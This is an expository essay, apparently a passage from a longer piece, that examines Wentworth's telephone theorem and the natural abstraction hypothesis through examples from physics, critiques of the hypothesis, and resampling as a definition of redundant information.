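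The objection has more force if the whole chain really is short. The theorem describes the limit as the chain grows longer, so it doesn't restrict what two noisy steps can transmit.

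## What survives in physical systems

When someone measures a toaster's temperature from across a kitchen, the heat reaches the thermometer through many layers of air, each of which affects the next. Wentworth gave this example when he introduced the theorem, along with a sealed box of gas, where the layers are moments in time instead of regions of space.

### A toaster and the air around it

The toaster is the source, and each layer is a closed shell of air around it. A shell is a Markov blanket only if it includes everything that happens in it during the measurement, because heat keeps crossing it. It must also include the infrared radiation passing through, which would otherwise carry information past the air.

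The drop in air temperature with distance does not by itself lose information. Wentworth compares it to a code, because someone who knows how temperature falls with distance can work backwards. Suppose the toaster is a ball with a radius of 10 cm, its surface is 200 degrees warmer than the room, and the air is perfectly still. Once the temperatures have settled, the air is 20 degrees warmer than the room at 1 metre from the ball's centre and 10 degrees warmer at 2 metres. Multiplying the excess temperature by the distance in metres gives 20 at every shell, because the same amount of heat crosses each shell every second. This product is a deterministic constraint. Its formula uses a different distance at each layer, which the theorem allows.

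Air currents lose information. A draught that shifts the thermometer reading by 1 degree changes the estimate of the toaster's temperature by 10 degrees at 1 metre and by 20 degrees at 2 metres. But a draught moves heat without destroying it, so an observer with instruments all over a distant shell could still estimate how much heat the toaster had given off, even after losing track of when it left and in which direction.

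### A box of gas

A litre of air in a sealed box contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and its microscopic state consists of six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity. Layer Mn is the complete list of these numbers n seconds after the box is sealed.

If a gas is in a container with rigid walls that let no heat through, its total energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same over time. Collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, and no molecules enter or leave. Momentum does change, because the walls push back on molecules that bounce off them. Wentworth argued that chaotic collisions eventually wipe out all other information, which is why people describe a gas by these three quantities.

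Temperature, density and pressure leave out the size of the box, so he was not quite right to call them an equivalent description. If one box has twice the volume of another, twice as many molecules of the same gas and twice the energy, both boxes have the same temperature, density and pressure.

In a simple example, a gas has two molecules, each starting with 0 or 1 units of energy, chosen by a fair coin flip, so the source has 2 bits of entropy. At each step there is a 10% chance that the molecules swap energies. The total energy never changes, so the 1.5 bits it carries about the source survive. The other half bit comes from which molecule has the energy when there is only one unit, which happens half the time. That information fades exactly as the whispered bit does in the telephone game with 10% errors. A snapshot therefore carries 1.77 bits about the source after one step, 1.54 after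 five and almost exactly 1.5 after twenty.

### Gibbs ensembles

Physicists already describe gases in this way. In a book published in 1902, J. Willard Gibbs set out several standard probability distributions over microscopic states, known as ensembles. For an isolated box, the ensemble fixes the energy, number of molecules and volume, and gives equal probability to every state that fits. If the box can exchange heat with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a state x is

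P(x) = e^(−E(x)/kT) / Z

where E(x) is the energy of the state, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If molecules can also come and go, their number appears in the exponent beside the energy.

In each case, the distribution depends on the microscopic state only through conserved quantities. As Daniel Filan noted on AXRP, such distributions are as uncertain as possible given constraints like the average energy. Wentworth took the success of Gibbs's method as evidence for his approach. Statistical mechanics uses conserved quantities to predict states far away in time, and he saw the telephone theorem as extending the idea to any direction.

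The theorem provides only part of Gibbs's method, though. It shows that surviving information must be carried by quantities on which the layers agree, but it doesn't show that everything else is as uncertain as possible, or that energy, number and volume are the only quantities that qualify. Wentworth said that anyone who found another constraint on the molecules might want to add it to the list.

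Some systems have many more conserved quantities. When two identical hard balls collide on a line, they exchange velocities. If many such balls move around a ring, collisions pass the velocities from ball to ball, but the list of velocities never changes. Two rings with the same total energy can therefore behave differently forever. Physicists describe systems like this with a generalized Gibbs ensemble, which has a term in the exponent for each extra conserved quantity. *Observation of a generalized Gibbs ensemble in photonics* (2025) reports such an ensemble in a system of light.

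### Reversible dynamics lose nothing

The two-molecule gas lost information because its swaps were random. If the molecules instead swap energies at every step, anyone who knows the number of steps can work out each molecule's starting energy, just as they could recover the original bit in a telephone game where every player reverses it. The full 2 bits therefore survive.

The same is true of any closed system with deterministic, reversible laws, such as an ideal gas of hard balls in a perfectly isolated box. Each complete snapshot determines the next one and the previous one. For a source with finite entropy,

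I(M0; Mn) = H(M0) at every layer

The theorem still holds, but it discards nothing. Its surviving quantity is the entire starting state:

fn(Mn) = the state found by running Mn backwards for n steps

This function always returns M0, so its value is the same at every layer. By the theorem's standard, the starting position of every molecule survives just as well as the energy.

The result that physicists expect requires incomplete snapshots or noisy dynamics. The snapshots could have limited precision, as real measurements do, but then they may not form a Markov chain.

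For example, a ball moves around a ring of four squares, one square per step. It starts on a random square, and a single fair coin flip decides whether it always moves clockwise or always anticlockwise. The snapshots record its square but not its direction. After one step, the ball is on one of the two squares next to its start, so the snapshot carries 1 of the 2 bits about the starting square. After two steps, it is opposite its start whichever way it went, so the snapshot carries both bits. The information alternates between 1 and 2 bits forever. The data processing inequality fails because the unrecorded direction carries information past the first snapshot, so the telephone theorem doesn't apply.

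### Chaos and limited precision

Wentworth answered the problem of reversible dynamics with chaos and quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. On AXRP, he illustrated this with billiard balls that lose no energy when they bounce. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. Thirty doublings turn an error of a nanometre into more than a metre, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about ten collisions.

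He also described the process in terms of bits. In a simple chaotic system, the first 10 bits of the state at one step depend on the first 11 bits one step earlier, the first 12 two steps earlier, and so on. So over time, the visible state depends on ever finer details of the initial state.

For an exact example, let the state be a row of random bits that extends forever in both directions, with a marker between two of them. At each step the marker moves one place to the right. This rule is reversible, because moving the marker back undoes it. An observer sees only the ten bits to the right of the marker. After one step, she still sees nine of the original ten. After ten steps she sees none of them, and the bits in view carry no information about the ones she first saw.

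Only the starting state of this system is random. The apparent noise comes from bits that were always there but too fine for her to see. Her snapshots form a Markov chain because each new bit is independent of everything she has seen. An observer who can see twenty bits loses all of them after twenty steps instead of ten. If the system also contains a bit that never moves, both observers keep that bit forever. Better instruments therefore make the details last longer without changing what remains in the end.

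Filan, who believes that physics is deterministic, asked why anyone should have limited precision. An observer is part of the physical world, and in many-worlds quantum mechanics different states of the world always lead to different later states. Chaos also makes the balls' motion extremely sensitive to their starting positions, so in a sense everything is measuring everything else, and one might expect an observer to end up with an excellent record of the balls.

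Wentworth replied that different states of the balls can give an observer the same observations, even if they never lead to the same later state of the world. He added that a person contains thousands of moles of atoms and the rest of the universe contains vastly more, so the person's atoms can't encode the state of all the others unless the others have some extremely simple structure. Filan asked whether the universe's low-entropy initial state might be such a structure, but they moved on without settling it.

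The argument from size explains why nobody can record everything, but not why a person can't record the state of one billiard table. Wentworth relied on experience for that, arguing that someone who guesses the positions of the balls and then checks them with a more precise instrument will find that the guesses contained little information. This is a good reason to study observers with limited precision. But the layers are then one observer's readings rather than complete Markov blankets, and the example of the ball on the ring shows that the theorem can fail for such readings.

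A property called mixing avoids this problem. A gas is mixing if, among states with the same energy, number of molecules and volume, any reading of limited precision becomes nearly independent of earlier readings after a long enough time. Its readings eventually keep only information about those three quantities, whether or not the readings form a Markov chain. But this follows directly from mixing, without the telephone theorem, and it is hard to prove that a realistic gas is mixing.

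Henri Poincaré proved that a closed mechanical system confined to a finite region almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. But different starting states return at different times, so these returns do not restore the lost information. In a mixing gas, a reading at any one late moment still gives almost no information about the molecules' starting positions.

Quantum uncertainty supports Wentworth's argument less than he suggests. It limits how precisely anyone can know a molecule's position and velocity together, so even a perfect instrument couldn't avoid the effects of chaos. But a closed quantum system evolves reversibly, so the complete state of a box loses information only if something outside interacts with the box.

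The walls of a real box jostle the gas molecules at random, which erases details even when the gas follows reversible laws. But walls that do this normally let heat through as well. If the temperature difference between the gas and the room halves every hour, only about a thousandth of it remains after ten hours, and information about the initial energy is eventually lost too. The usual description of a gas works because collisions scramble the molecules in a tiny fraction of a second, while heat takes much longer to leak out. The infinite limit misses this difference in timing, because it preserves either the complete state, if the box is perfectly isolated, or not even the energy, if the box leaks heat.

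### The cost of direct calculation

A theory of which quantities survive would be most useful for systems that physicists haven't worked out. The direct method is to calculate the distribution of some variables given others far away, summing over every possible state of the variables in between. With 100 yes-or-no variables in between, a brute-force sum has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, terms.

Some graphs allow shortcuts. For example, a chain can be handled one link at a time. But the problem is #P-hard for Bayes nets in general, as Wentworth knew, so no shortcut is likely to work for all of them.

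Even writing down the predicted probabilities can take too much space. In one of Wentworth's examples, the task is to predict the state of some patches of wood in a chair from patches in another part of the chair. If there are 20 patches to predict and each has 10 possible states, a full table contains 10²⁰ probabilities for each combination of states of the other patches.

Checking constraints can take much less computation, as Wentworth hoped. To confirm that the energy of a gas stays the same, we only need to show that a collision between two molecules preserves it, and that a bounce off the wall does too. The result then holds for any number of molecules, with no integral over their positions. Finding an unknown constraint is harder, but can still be done by solving equations.

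In a box of gas, we can also look for a single function whose value stays constant over time, as energy does. This rules out the function that runs the gas backwards, because its formula changes with the number of steps. In a mixing gas, every such function depends only on energy, number of molecules and volume. We need a different search for the toaster, because its constraint involves the distance of each shell.

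### Why small regions hide chaos

Before he had the telephone theorem, Wentworth planned to start from linear systems. He could already compute summaries for networks of Gaussian variables, and he hoped to treat more complicated systems as approximately linear in each small region. He would then measure how fast nearby trajectories separate in each region to work out which information chaos destroys.

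The plan failed almost at once because a chaotic trajectory typically leaves a small region, makes a large loop and returns close to where it began. Inside the region, its path looks like that of an ordinary, predictable system. A local approximation can show how quickly trajectories separate while they are in the region, but not how the loop outside will mix them when they come back.

A Bayes net can represent a chaotic system if each variable has a separate copy for every moment, with arrows running forward in time. This answers one reader's objection that chaos needs feedback, while a Bayes net has no loops. Wentworth confirmed that a net that repeats the same rule at each moment can represent any dynamical system. He added that the telephone theorem covers chaotic systems but doesn't depend on chaos.

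The flow-box theorem, a standard result, says that near any point where a smooth system is moving, there are smooth coordinates in which all the trajectories are parallel straight lines. If the state has d dimensions, d − 1 numbers specify which line a trajectory is on, and these numbers stay constant along it. Every smooth system therefore has d − 1 independent conserved quantities in a small enough region around such a point, even if it is chaotic and has none overall.

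For example, suppose a point in the plane moves directly away from the origin at a speed equal to its distance from the origin. The ratio y/x stays constant along each trajectory, so it is a conserved quantity in any small region to the right of the origin. But a smooth function that is constant along every trajectory and also defined at the origin must be constant everywhere. All the trajectories start arbitrarily close to the origin, so the function must have the same value on all of them.

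Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, used neural networks to track how conserved quantities disappear as a region grows. They trained one network to represent a function that stays constant along the direction of motion, then trained more networks one at a time, each penalized for repeating what the earlier ones had found. The method tests the equations of motion at 50,000 sampled points and doesn't need to follow any trajectory for long, so it is close to the kind of search Wentworth had in mind.

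The Hénon–Heiles system has a four-dimensional state and an adjustable parameter. In small boxes around a point where the system is moving, the networks found three conserved quantities, as the flow-box theorem predicts. The third was lost when the box grew large enough to include a point where all motion stops. At one parameter value in the study, two conserved quantities exist everywhere, and both survived in the larger boxes. At values far enough from it, only the energy survived.

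At parameter values close to the special one, the networks still seemed to find two conserved quantities in every box tested, although only energy is conserved overall. Adriazola and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't precisely detect when the second quantity is lost. They also tested a frictionless double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. The number of conserved quantities fell from three to two to one as the box grew, but neither change had a sharp boundary.

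### Learning conserved quantities from data

Other researchers start from recorded motion rather than equations. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, trained neural networks to produce a number that stays nearly constant along each trajectory, then searched for a formula that does the same. The formula also had to give different values on different trajectories, which ruled out constants such as 7. In tests on nine simulated systems, the method found a law in all four that Ray counted as having one and reported none in the other five.

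The success on systems without a law matters because chaotic systems can produce almost constant quantities, which earlier methods often mistook for laws. But Ray chose the search method separately for each kind of system. For the Lotka–Volterra predator-prey model, whose law involves logarithms, the candidate terms included logarithms. The five systems counted as having no law include a double pendulum, which conserves energy unless there is friction.

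In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested whether constancy alone is enough to identify energy. They trained networks on a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring, rewarding outputs that changed little from moment to moment but differed between trajectories. R², the squared correlation between the output and the true energy (1 is a perfect linear match), was 0.71 for the projectile but below 0.001 for the other two. When they also gave the networks some information about the true energy at the start of each trajectory, R² was at least 0.996 for all three.

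Low correlation doesn't prove that the networks learned nothing about energy. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, and some of these functions have no linear correlation with the original. The telephone theorem likewise identifies a surviving quantity only up to a relabelling of its values. But the training compared moments only 0.005 seconds apart, so a slowly changing output could score well without being conserved.

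In another test, Bukowski and colleagues trained a model to predict motion one step at a time. Its predictions over 200 steps were fairly accurate, but energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much in the predicted trajectories as in the true ones. These ratios are so large because the true energy is constant apart from tiny numerical errors. For the pendulum, the predicted energy varied by less than 0.2% of the range of energies in the data. However, the simulated pendulum ran for only one second, and small errors in energy can accumulate over a longer run.

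### Attempts on larger systems

All of these systems are far simpler than a litre of gas, and most have known laws to check the answer against. Wentworth wanted a program that could take a detailed simulation of any system and return its natural abstractions. In 2021 he thought he was very close to one, but a year later he reported still having no efficient algorithm.

He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He says this basically didn't work. The Game of Life destroys information, so reversibility can't have been the obstacle. For example, a grid with a single live cell and an empty grid both become empty at the next step. But patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no program can predict the long-term fate of every pattern.

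Wentworth said he got better results with a neural network that generates images, where computing abstractions that were local, in a certain sense, had worked quite well. He hadn't written up either experiment, so other researchers lacked the details to check the success or learn from the failure.

Jenner, Lang and Chan suggested an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. A researcher would train a network to model the images, then look for the smallest summary that makes each image's 784 pixels independent of one another. Ideally, this summary would record the digit and the handwriting style. They warned that the calculations might be impractical and the summary hard to interpret. MNIST is also a poor test of the telephone theorem, because the data contain only the pixels, not the writer's intention or the pen's movement. Without those variables,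 there is no obvious sequence of nested blankets leading from the writer to the image.

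## What the theorem does not say about the summary

The telephone theorem does not imply that the surviving information is small, that one summary of a thing serves everyone far away from it, or that different minds would store this summary as the same separate concepts. With so few experiments on large systems, readers have often relied on the theorem for these general claims about abstractions. A weaker claim about distant observers is easy to prove, however.

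### How large the summary can be

Suppose the message in a game of telephone is a million random bits, and every player repeats all of them exactly. The posterior summary at every layer then gives probability 1 to the right message. This satisfies the theorem, even though the summary is as large as the source. If the players copy only k of the bits exactly and garble each of the others 10% of the time, only those k bits survive. The theorem therefore allows any whole number of surviving bits from zero to a million.

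Computers copy files this accurately all the time. A memory chip holding a million bits contains far more than a million atoms, so even this summary is much smaller than the physical system. But the theorem doesn't imply that the summary will be smaller than the system. In the perfectly isolated box of gas, for example, the surviving summary was the entire starting state.

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth wrote that the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that far-away information fits in a small summary, was "now basically proven", assuming the post's proofs held up. But in the same passage he noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary, and that deterministic computation "makes things tricky".

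Jenner, Lang and Chan objected in 2023 that low dimension is the main point of the claim, and that none of the theorems address it. Wentworth replied that he had been a bit overexcited and had treated deterministic constraints as if they implied low dimension in practice, based on intuitions from physics. He now thought that this was arguably not true in general. The intuition fits an ordinary gas but fails for the ring of identical hard balls, which preserves its whole list of velocities.

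For continuous variables, it isn't clear what it means to call the summary low-dimensional. We can pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123… and 0.456… become 0.142536…. The theorem allows any relabelling of the summary, including this one, so every summary made of finitely many numbers could count as one-dimensional. To rule this out, we have to require that the summary be smooth, or that it still work when measured with a small error.

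Jenner, Lang and Chan believe that our universe has small summaries at large distances. They regard this as an empirical claim, because some mathematical structures clearly lack such summaries. The evidence so far comes mostly from intuition and examples, such as Wentworth's random Gaussian networks, where about three dimensions survived at a connection strength he chose.

### The exponential-family hope

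Wentworth hoped to get further with a classical result in statistics, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It concerns exponential families, which are sets of probability distributions of the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) · e^(θ1·t1(x) + … + θk·tk(x)) / Z(θ)

The functions t1, …, tk are called features, and the parameters θ1, …, θk are their weights. Gibbs's distribution for a box that exchanges heat with its surroundings has this form, with energy as its only feature.

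Suppose someone takes many independent measurements to estimate some unknown parameters. If the measurements are normally distributed, their sum and the sum of their squares are sufficient, whether there are a thousand measurements or a million. If they instead follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the smallest sufficient statistic is the complete sorted list. According to the theorem, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed as the measurements accumulate. (The theorem assumes that the range of possible measurements doesn't depend on the parameters.)

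Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends this result from independent measurements to causal models. Some variables may then break the exponential form, but their number is roughly proportional to the dimension of the summary. He wanted the extension because it would let a program store a few feature functions and their weights instead of an enormous table of probabilities.

The theorem can't show that the summary is small, because it starts from a small summary and derives that the distribution is exponential. If ten numbers summarize a million variables, nearly all the variables must follow the exponential form. But every variable could be an exception if the summary needs a million numbers, and then the theorem doesn't constrain the distribution at all.

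*Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) argues for the exponential form without assuming that the summary is small. The posterior at one layer is a weighted average of posteriors at the layer before it, and averaging tends to spread probability out. Wentworth therefore expected the posterior to become as uncertain as possible, apart from whatever the chain conserves. He called the argument hand-wavy but said he had checked that it works on small systems. However, the argument doesn't limit how many quantities the chain conserves. In the million-bit game, the players conserve every bit, so the only compatible distribution puts all its probability on the actual message.

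The other argument in that post uses the generalized theorem, so it does assume a small summary. It also needs a result about how the variables depend on one another once the summary is known. By 2023 Wentworth had told Jenner, Lang and Chan that his proof of that result was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the exponential form he had hoped to prove was wrong too.

He had also suggested, in a comment on the original post, that strong information flow in one direction might limit the flow in others. For example, if a cell in a grid can hold only one bit, it can't pass one message east and a different one north at the same time. But a million such cells side by side can still carry a million bits east, so the limit on each cell doesn't make the summary of a large region small.

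### Predicting outwards from the source

Lang objected that the theorem summarizes distant layers instead of the source. He called M0 the receiver, because it is the variable being predicted, and complained that the theorem varies only the sender.

From the receiver's point of view, the theorem describes a kind of abstraction. Let M0 be the reading of a thermometer on a kitchen table, and let each successive layer lie further from it. Then fn(Mn) is the smallest adequate summary of layer n for predicting that reading, and these summaries converge as n grows. But the theorem covers only one thermometer. Someone who wants to describe a toaster to all distant observers needs a summary that keeps working as the observer moves away.

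Within a single chain, such a summary exists. Suppose g(M0) is adequate for predicting layer n, which means that P(Mn | g(M0)) = P(Mn | M0). The next layer depends on the source only through layer n, so

P(Mn+1 | M0) = the sum over all values m of P(Mn+1 | Mn = m) · P(Mn = m | M0)

We can replace the last factor with P(Mn = m | g(M0)) without changing its value. The sum then depends on the source only through g(M0), so g(M0) is also adequate for layer n+1 and, by the same argument, for every later layer. The smallest adequate summary can therefore lose detail as the observer moves away, but it cannot gain any.

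However, the summary may never lose any information. In the single-bit game with 10% errors, even the twentieth player is very slightly more likely to hear a 1 if the original was a 1, so the smallest exact summary is still the whole bit.

An approximate version is more useful. The information about layer n that a summary g(M0) leaves out is I(M0; Mn | g(M0)). For any fixed value of the summary, the source and the layers still form a Markov chain, so by the data processing inequality this loss can't increase with distance. In the two-bit game, a summary that keeps only the second bit, which the players copy exactly, leaves out 0.0001 bits at the twentieth layer, so someone who cares only about that layer and beyond can ignore the first bit.

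A summary that is adequate for one chain of layers may be inadequate for another. Suppose the source consists of two independent bits, A and B, and that one wire carries A east while another carries B north, both without errors. If the layers are successive lines further east, A is an adequate summary of the source. But an observer in the north needs B, and A contains no information about B.

We could instead draw the layers as closed loops around the source. A summary that is adequate for one loop is adequate for everything outside it. But it has to include both signals, like the summary of Filan's house with two antennas, and with a thousand wires it would need a thousand bits.

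There are many ways to draw a sequence of blankets, each with its own surviving features. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 update, listed as an open problem whether these features could be compressed. His best guess was a single exponential formula for the whole system, made up of many local terms. Adding up some of the terms would give the constraint for any particular sequence. His arguments for this formula were rough and needed extra assumptions. He later tried to remove the dependence on one sequence by resampling.

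### Information that nobody can use

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. Wentworth accepted this assumption in 2020, when a reader asked him about encrypted summaries. *Natural Abstractions* shows how much it matters using a one-way permutation, a reversible shuffling of messages that is easy to carry out but extremely hard to undo.

One candidate takes a prime number p and a suitable number g, and replaces each number x with the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. With p = 11 and g = 2, for example, 3 becomes 8, 4 becomes 5 and 8 becomes 3. A table of ten entries is enough to undo this, but if p is a well-chosen prime with a thousand digits, no published method would let an ordinary computer undo it in a reasonable time.

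Suppose the first player in a game of telephone whispers the shuffled message and everyone after her repeats it exactly. Each shuffled message comes from exactly one original, so the mutual information stays at its maximum, and the posterior summary at every layer gives probability 1 to the correct original. But no actual player could work out the original from what she heard. She could shuffle a guess and check whether it matched, but there would be far too many possibilities to try.

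Two minds could therefore have exactly the same information without being able to understand each other. If one stores x and the other stores the shuffled version, it is easy to translate from the first to the second but practically impossible to translate back. When people say that different minds learn the same abstractions, they usually mean that translation is fairly easy in both directions. Alignment researchers who hope to find human concepts inside a neural network also need translation to be easy.

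Information can also be hard to use even when it isn't encrypted. A reader of Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) gave the example of two programs that behave identically. One has short functions that each do one job, and the other has long, repetitive functions that each do ten. People find the first much easier to reason about.

Jenner, Lang and Chan mention existing work on a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits. Moving the telephone theorem into that setting would take more than a new definition, because its proof relies on the fact that information about the source never increases along the chain, whereas usable information can increase. If one player has a computer powerful enough to undo the shuffling and whispers the result, later players will understand a message that earlier players could not.

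Wentworth said he totally agreed that his results ignored encoding. It had been the main thing he was working on for the previous month.

### Splitting the summary into concepts

People have separate concepts for the speed of a gear and its temperature. The theorem gives all the surviving information as a single summary and doesn't determine how to divide it into such concepts. Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that someone could instead track a weighted sum of the gear's speed and temperature. Varying the weights gives a continuous range of possible concepts, and no result in Wentworth's work picks out the two that people use. Jenner, Lang and Chan would accept slightly imprecise boundaries, since minds with different goals might do best with slightly different concepts, but they think the concepts should not blend into one another.

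Even if we require the concepts to be independent, the theorem doesn't determine which ones to use. Suppose two independent fair bits, A and B, survive at a distance, and let C be 1 exactly when A and B differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, and together they determine the third. We can therefore describe the surviving information completely with A and B, with A and C, or with B and C.

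Another reader of *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* suggested that minds separate concepts because they need different information in different situations. A mechanic timing a machine needs to know how fast a gear turns, while someone about to touch the gear needs to know how hot it is. This would explain why nobody has a concept for the sum of speed and temperature. But it makes concepts depend on the questions people ask, which Wentworth's definition by distance was supposed to avoid.

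The environment might help determine which variables to use instead. In the example with two wires, observers in the east receive only A and observers in the north receive only B, so nobody who looks in just one direction can work out C. The different directions therefore pick out A and B, although they also make it harder to find one small summary. This works only because each wire carries one bit, and a general theorem would have to show that real environments separate information in a similar way.

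Wentworth was still looking for such a theorem in 2025. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* asks why a water bottle seems like a natural thing to have a concept of, while its left half doesn't. It treats the telephone theorem as a start toward an answer based on the structure of the environment. It suggests that a more complete answer would show that information travelling long distances must have a certain form, and that this form splits cleanly into terms that each involve only a few variables.

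### A shared "global ontology"

An ontology here is the collection of things and concepts that a model of the world uses. In his original post on the telephone theorem, Wentworth argued that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", and that each agent's ontology is an estimate of a subset of it. He based this on a correspondence theorem he had proved earlier, while trying to explain why new scientific theories reproduce the successes of old ones.

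His example was the gravitational constant. Suppose we can calculate it precisely from either of two large sets of measurements, X1 and X2, so that g1(X1) = g2(X2) with probability 1. Suppose also that a model has a variable U that explains the connection between the two sets, meaning that they are independent given U. The two calculated values are then independent given U but always equal, so U must determine them. Every such model must therefore contain the constant in some form, even if it represents gravity in a completely new way.

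Applying this to the telephone theorem requires a version that tolerates small disagreements, because layers may agree only in the limit. Wentworth assumed that the theorem would extend to approximations "in the obvious way", and this part of it does. If pv and qv are the probabilities, given U, that the first and second quantities have the value v, then the chance that they match is the sum of pv · qv over all values v. This sum is at most the largest pv, so someone who knows U and guesses the most likely value of the first quantity is right at least as often as the two quantities match.

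In the game with shrinking noise, for example, the tenth and eleventh players disagree about once in 10,000 rounds. Any variable that makes their bits independent therefore lets someone guess the tenth player's bit with an error rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. A similar argument works for quantities that get close without being equal. If two quantities are independent given U, their average squared difference given U is at least the variance of either one given U. In the example with pieces of string, the average lengths in the ninth and tenth generations typically differ by σ/32, so U must determine the ninth average to within about σ/32.

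This is a good reason to expect models of the same system to share information about it, but only if the models are accurate. The theorem requires them all to give the same probabilities for the observations, an assumption Wentworth said he would like to remove. The theorem also constrains only models that explain the connection between the layers, so a mind that never considers one of the layers doesn't need a variable that links them.

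The claim about a global ontology also requires that agents' ontologies contain nothing outside the global one. The theorem does not show this. It shows that each model contains the shared quantities, but a model can also contain any amount of other material. Wentworth limited his claim to agents that rely on natural abstractions, which assumes much of what the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to establish.

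To justify that assumption, he would need what he calls a selection theorem, a proof that evolution, training or some other selection pressure produces systems with a given property. Jenner, Lang and Chan found no selection theorem showing that different minds converge on the same abstractions. A later reviewer of their post said that any claim about what all minds learn must take account of learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. The reviewer also noted that two agents could come to believe in the same world while representing it in very different ways.

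The problem of encoding remains even when two models share a quantity. If U is the shuffled message from the telephone game, it determines the original message, as the correspondence theorem requires, but the agent that stores U can't recover the original. *Natural Latents* gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of another's, but that function may still be impractical to compute.

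## Removing the dependence on one chain: resampling and redundancy

The telephone theorem describes one sequence of nested blankets at a time. Each sequence has its own meaning of "far away" and its own summary, as in the example of the two wires running east and north. Some concepts don't fit such a sequence. Someone who has seen a few pencils expects the next one to have a graphite core in a wooden case, but this expectation doesn't depend on layers of space between the pencils.

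Wentworth proposed a remedy in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. He argued that "pencil" is a good concept because information about pencils is redundant. A person can learn what pencils are made of from any one of many pencils, and can then predict what is inside the others. He had noticed that the telephone theorem also requires redundancy, because information that crosses many layers must be present in each one. So he looked for a definition of redundant information that doesn't mention layers.

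### Discarding values and drawing new ones

The definition uses a procedure called resampling:

1. Draw a value for every variable from their joint distribution.
2. Pick one variable, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat the second step many times, picking a variable at random each time.

The redundant information is the information about the starting values that remains in the final values. If X(0) is the list of starting values and X(t) is the list after t replacements, the amount of redundant information is I(X(0); X(t)) for very large t.

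Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Wentworth wants to know which information about the starting point is lost slowly, whereas statisticians who use Gibbs sampling want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly.

He illustrates the idea with human genomes. Suppose we have 10,000 genomes that are identical at most positions, and 10% of them contain a particular mutation. If we discard one genome and draw a new one given the rest, the new one will match the others wherever they are all the same, and it will have the mutation with a probability of about 10%. After 10,000 replacements, most of the information about which genomes originally had the mutation is lost, but the share with the mutation has typically changed by only about 0.4 percentage points.

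This assumes that we didn't know in advance how common the mutation was. If we had known, we could learn nothing about one genome at that position from the others, and resampling would soon erase the starting share too. Redundancy therefore depends on the probabilities we start with. In a comment on the post, Lang argued that if the universe contains no real randomness, the probabilities belong to an observer, and so do the resulting abstractions, which would make them less natural. Wentworth told another reader that he was working with a single "God's eye" model of the world, and that he expected agents inside it to be able to measure only its natural abstractions.

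### A coin and its written record

The smallest example has two variables, a fair coin and a piece of paper that records how it landed. If the record is always right, the single bit they share survives any number of resamplings, because we can recover whichever value we discard from the other.

Now suppose the record is wrong 10% of the time, and we replace the coin and the record in turn. Each new coin matches the current record with probability 0.9, and each new record matches the current coin with probability 0.9. This is the telephone game with 10% errors, except that two players pass the bit back and forth, so the bit fades away as before. Wentworth estimated that each round of two replacements has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original value. The exact figure is 18%, because a second error can undo the first.

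For any two variables with finitely many values, each replacement is a move by the rook from the proof of the exact one-step theorem. The rook never leaves its block, and its position within the block eventually becomes independent of where it started. The only information that survives is which block the rook is in, and the amount of that information is the Gács–Körner common information of the two variables.

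With more variables, we can link any two possible states that differ in just one variable. Resampling conserves only which connected group of states the system started in. If every combination of values is possible, all the states are in one group, so resampling a finite system eventually erases all information about its starting state.

### Many measurements of a stick

This can take a long time, though. Suppose we measure a stick's length n times with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The variables are the true length and the n measurements. In each round, we draw a new length given the measurements, then draw all n measurements again given the new length.

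If we have plenty of data and little idea of the length beforehand, the new length equals the average measurement plus a random error of about σ/√n. The new measurements then have an average that differs from the new length by another error of the same size. The errors of the individual measurements vanish in the first round, but the average takes a slow random walk. Each round adds two errors, so after t rounds the average has typically moved by

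σ · √(2t/n)

Wentworth leaves out the 2 and gives the distance as about σ · √(t/n). With the 2 included, an error of 1 mm, and 10,000 measurements, the average moves by about 0.14 mm in 100 rounds and 1.4 mm in 10,000 rounds.

The table shows how much information about the starting values survives when σ is 1 mm and the stick's length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mm.

| Rounds | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements |
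|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 100 | 2.8 bits | 6.1 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.1 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits | 0.1 bits |

Whether the information survives depends on which limit we take first. With a fixed number of measurements, the information falls to zero if we run enough rounds. But if we fix the number of rounds and add measurements, the average moves less and less, and with infinitely many it would not move at all. After many rounds, the surviving information depends almost entirely on t/n, the ratio of rounds to measurements.

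Wentworth regards the average as the abstraction here because it lasts a long time when n is large. In this example, the time it lasts is proportional to the number of measurements. He notes that in many large models this time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so no practical amount of resampling would erase the information.

### What resampling counts as redundant

Resampling measures whether the rest of a system can restore a lost part. This can be possible even when the information can't be read off each part. In the earlier example with A, B and C, where C is 1 exactly when the fair bits A and B differ, resampling restores any discarded bit from the other two. The full 2 bits therefore survive, even though no single bit gives any information about any other.

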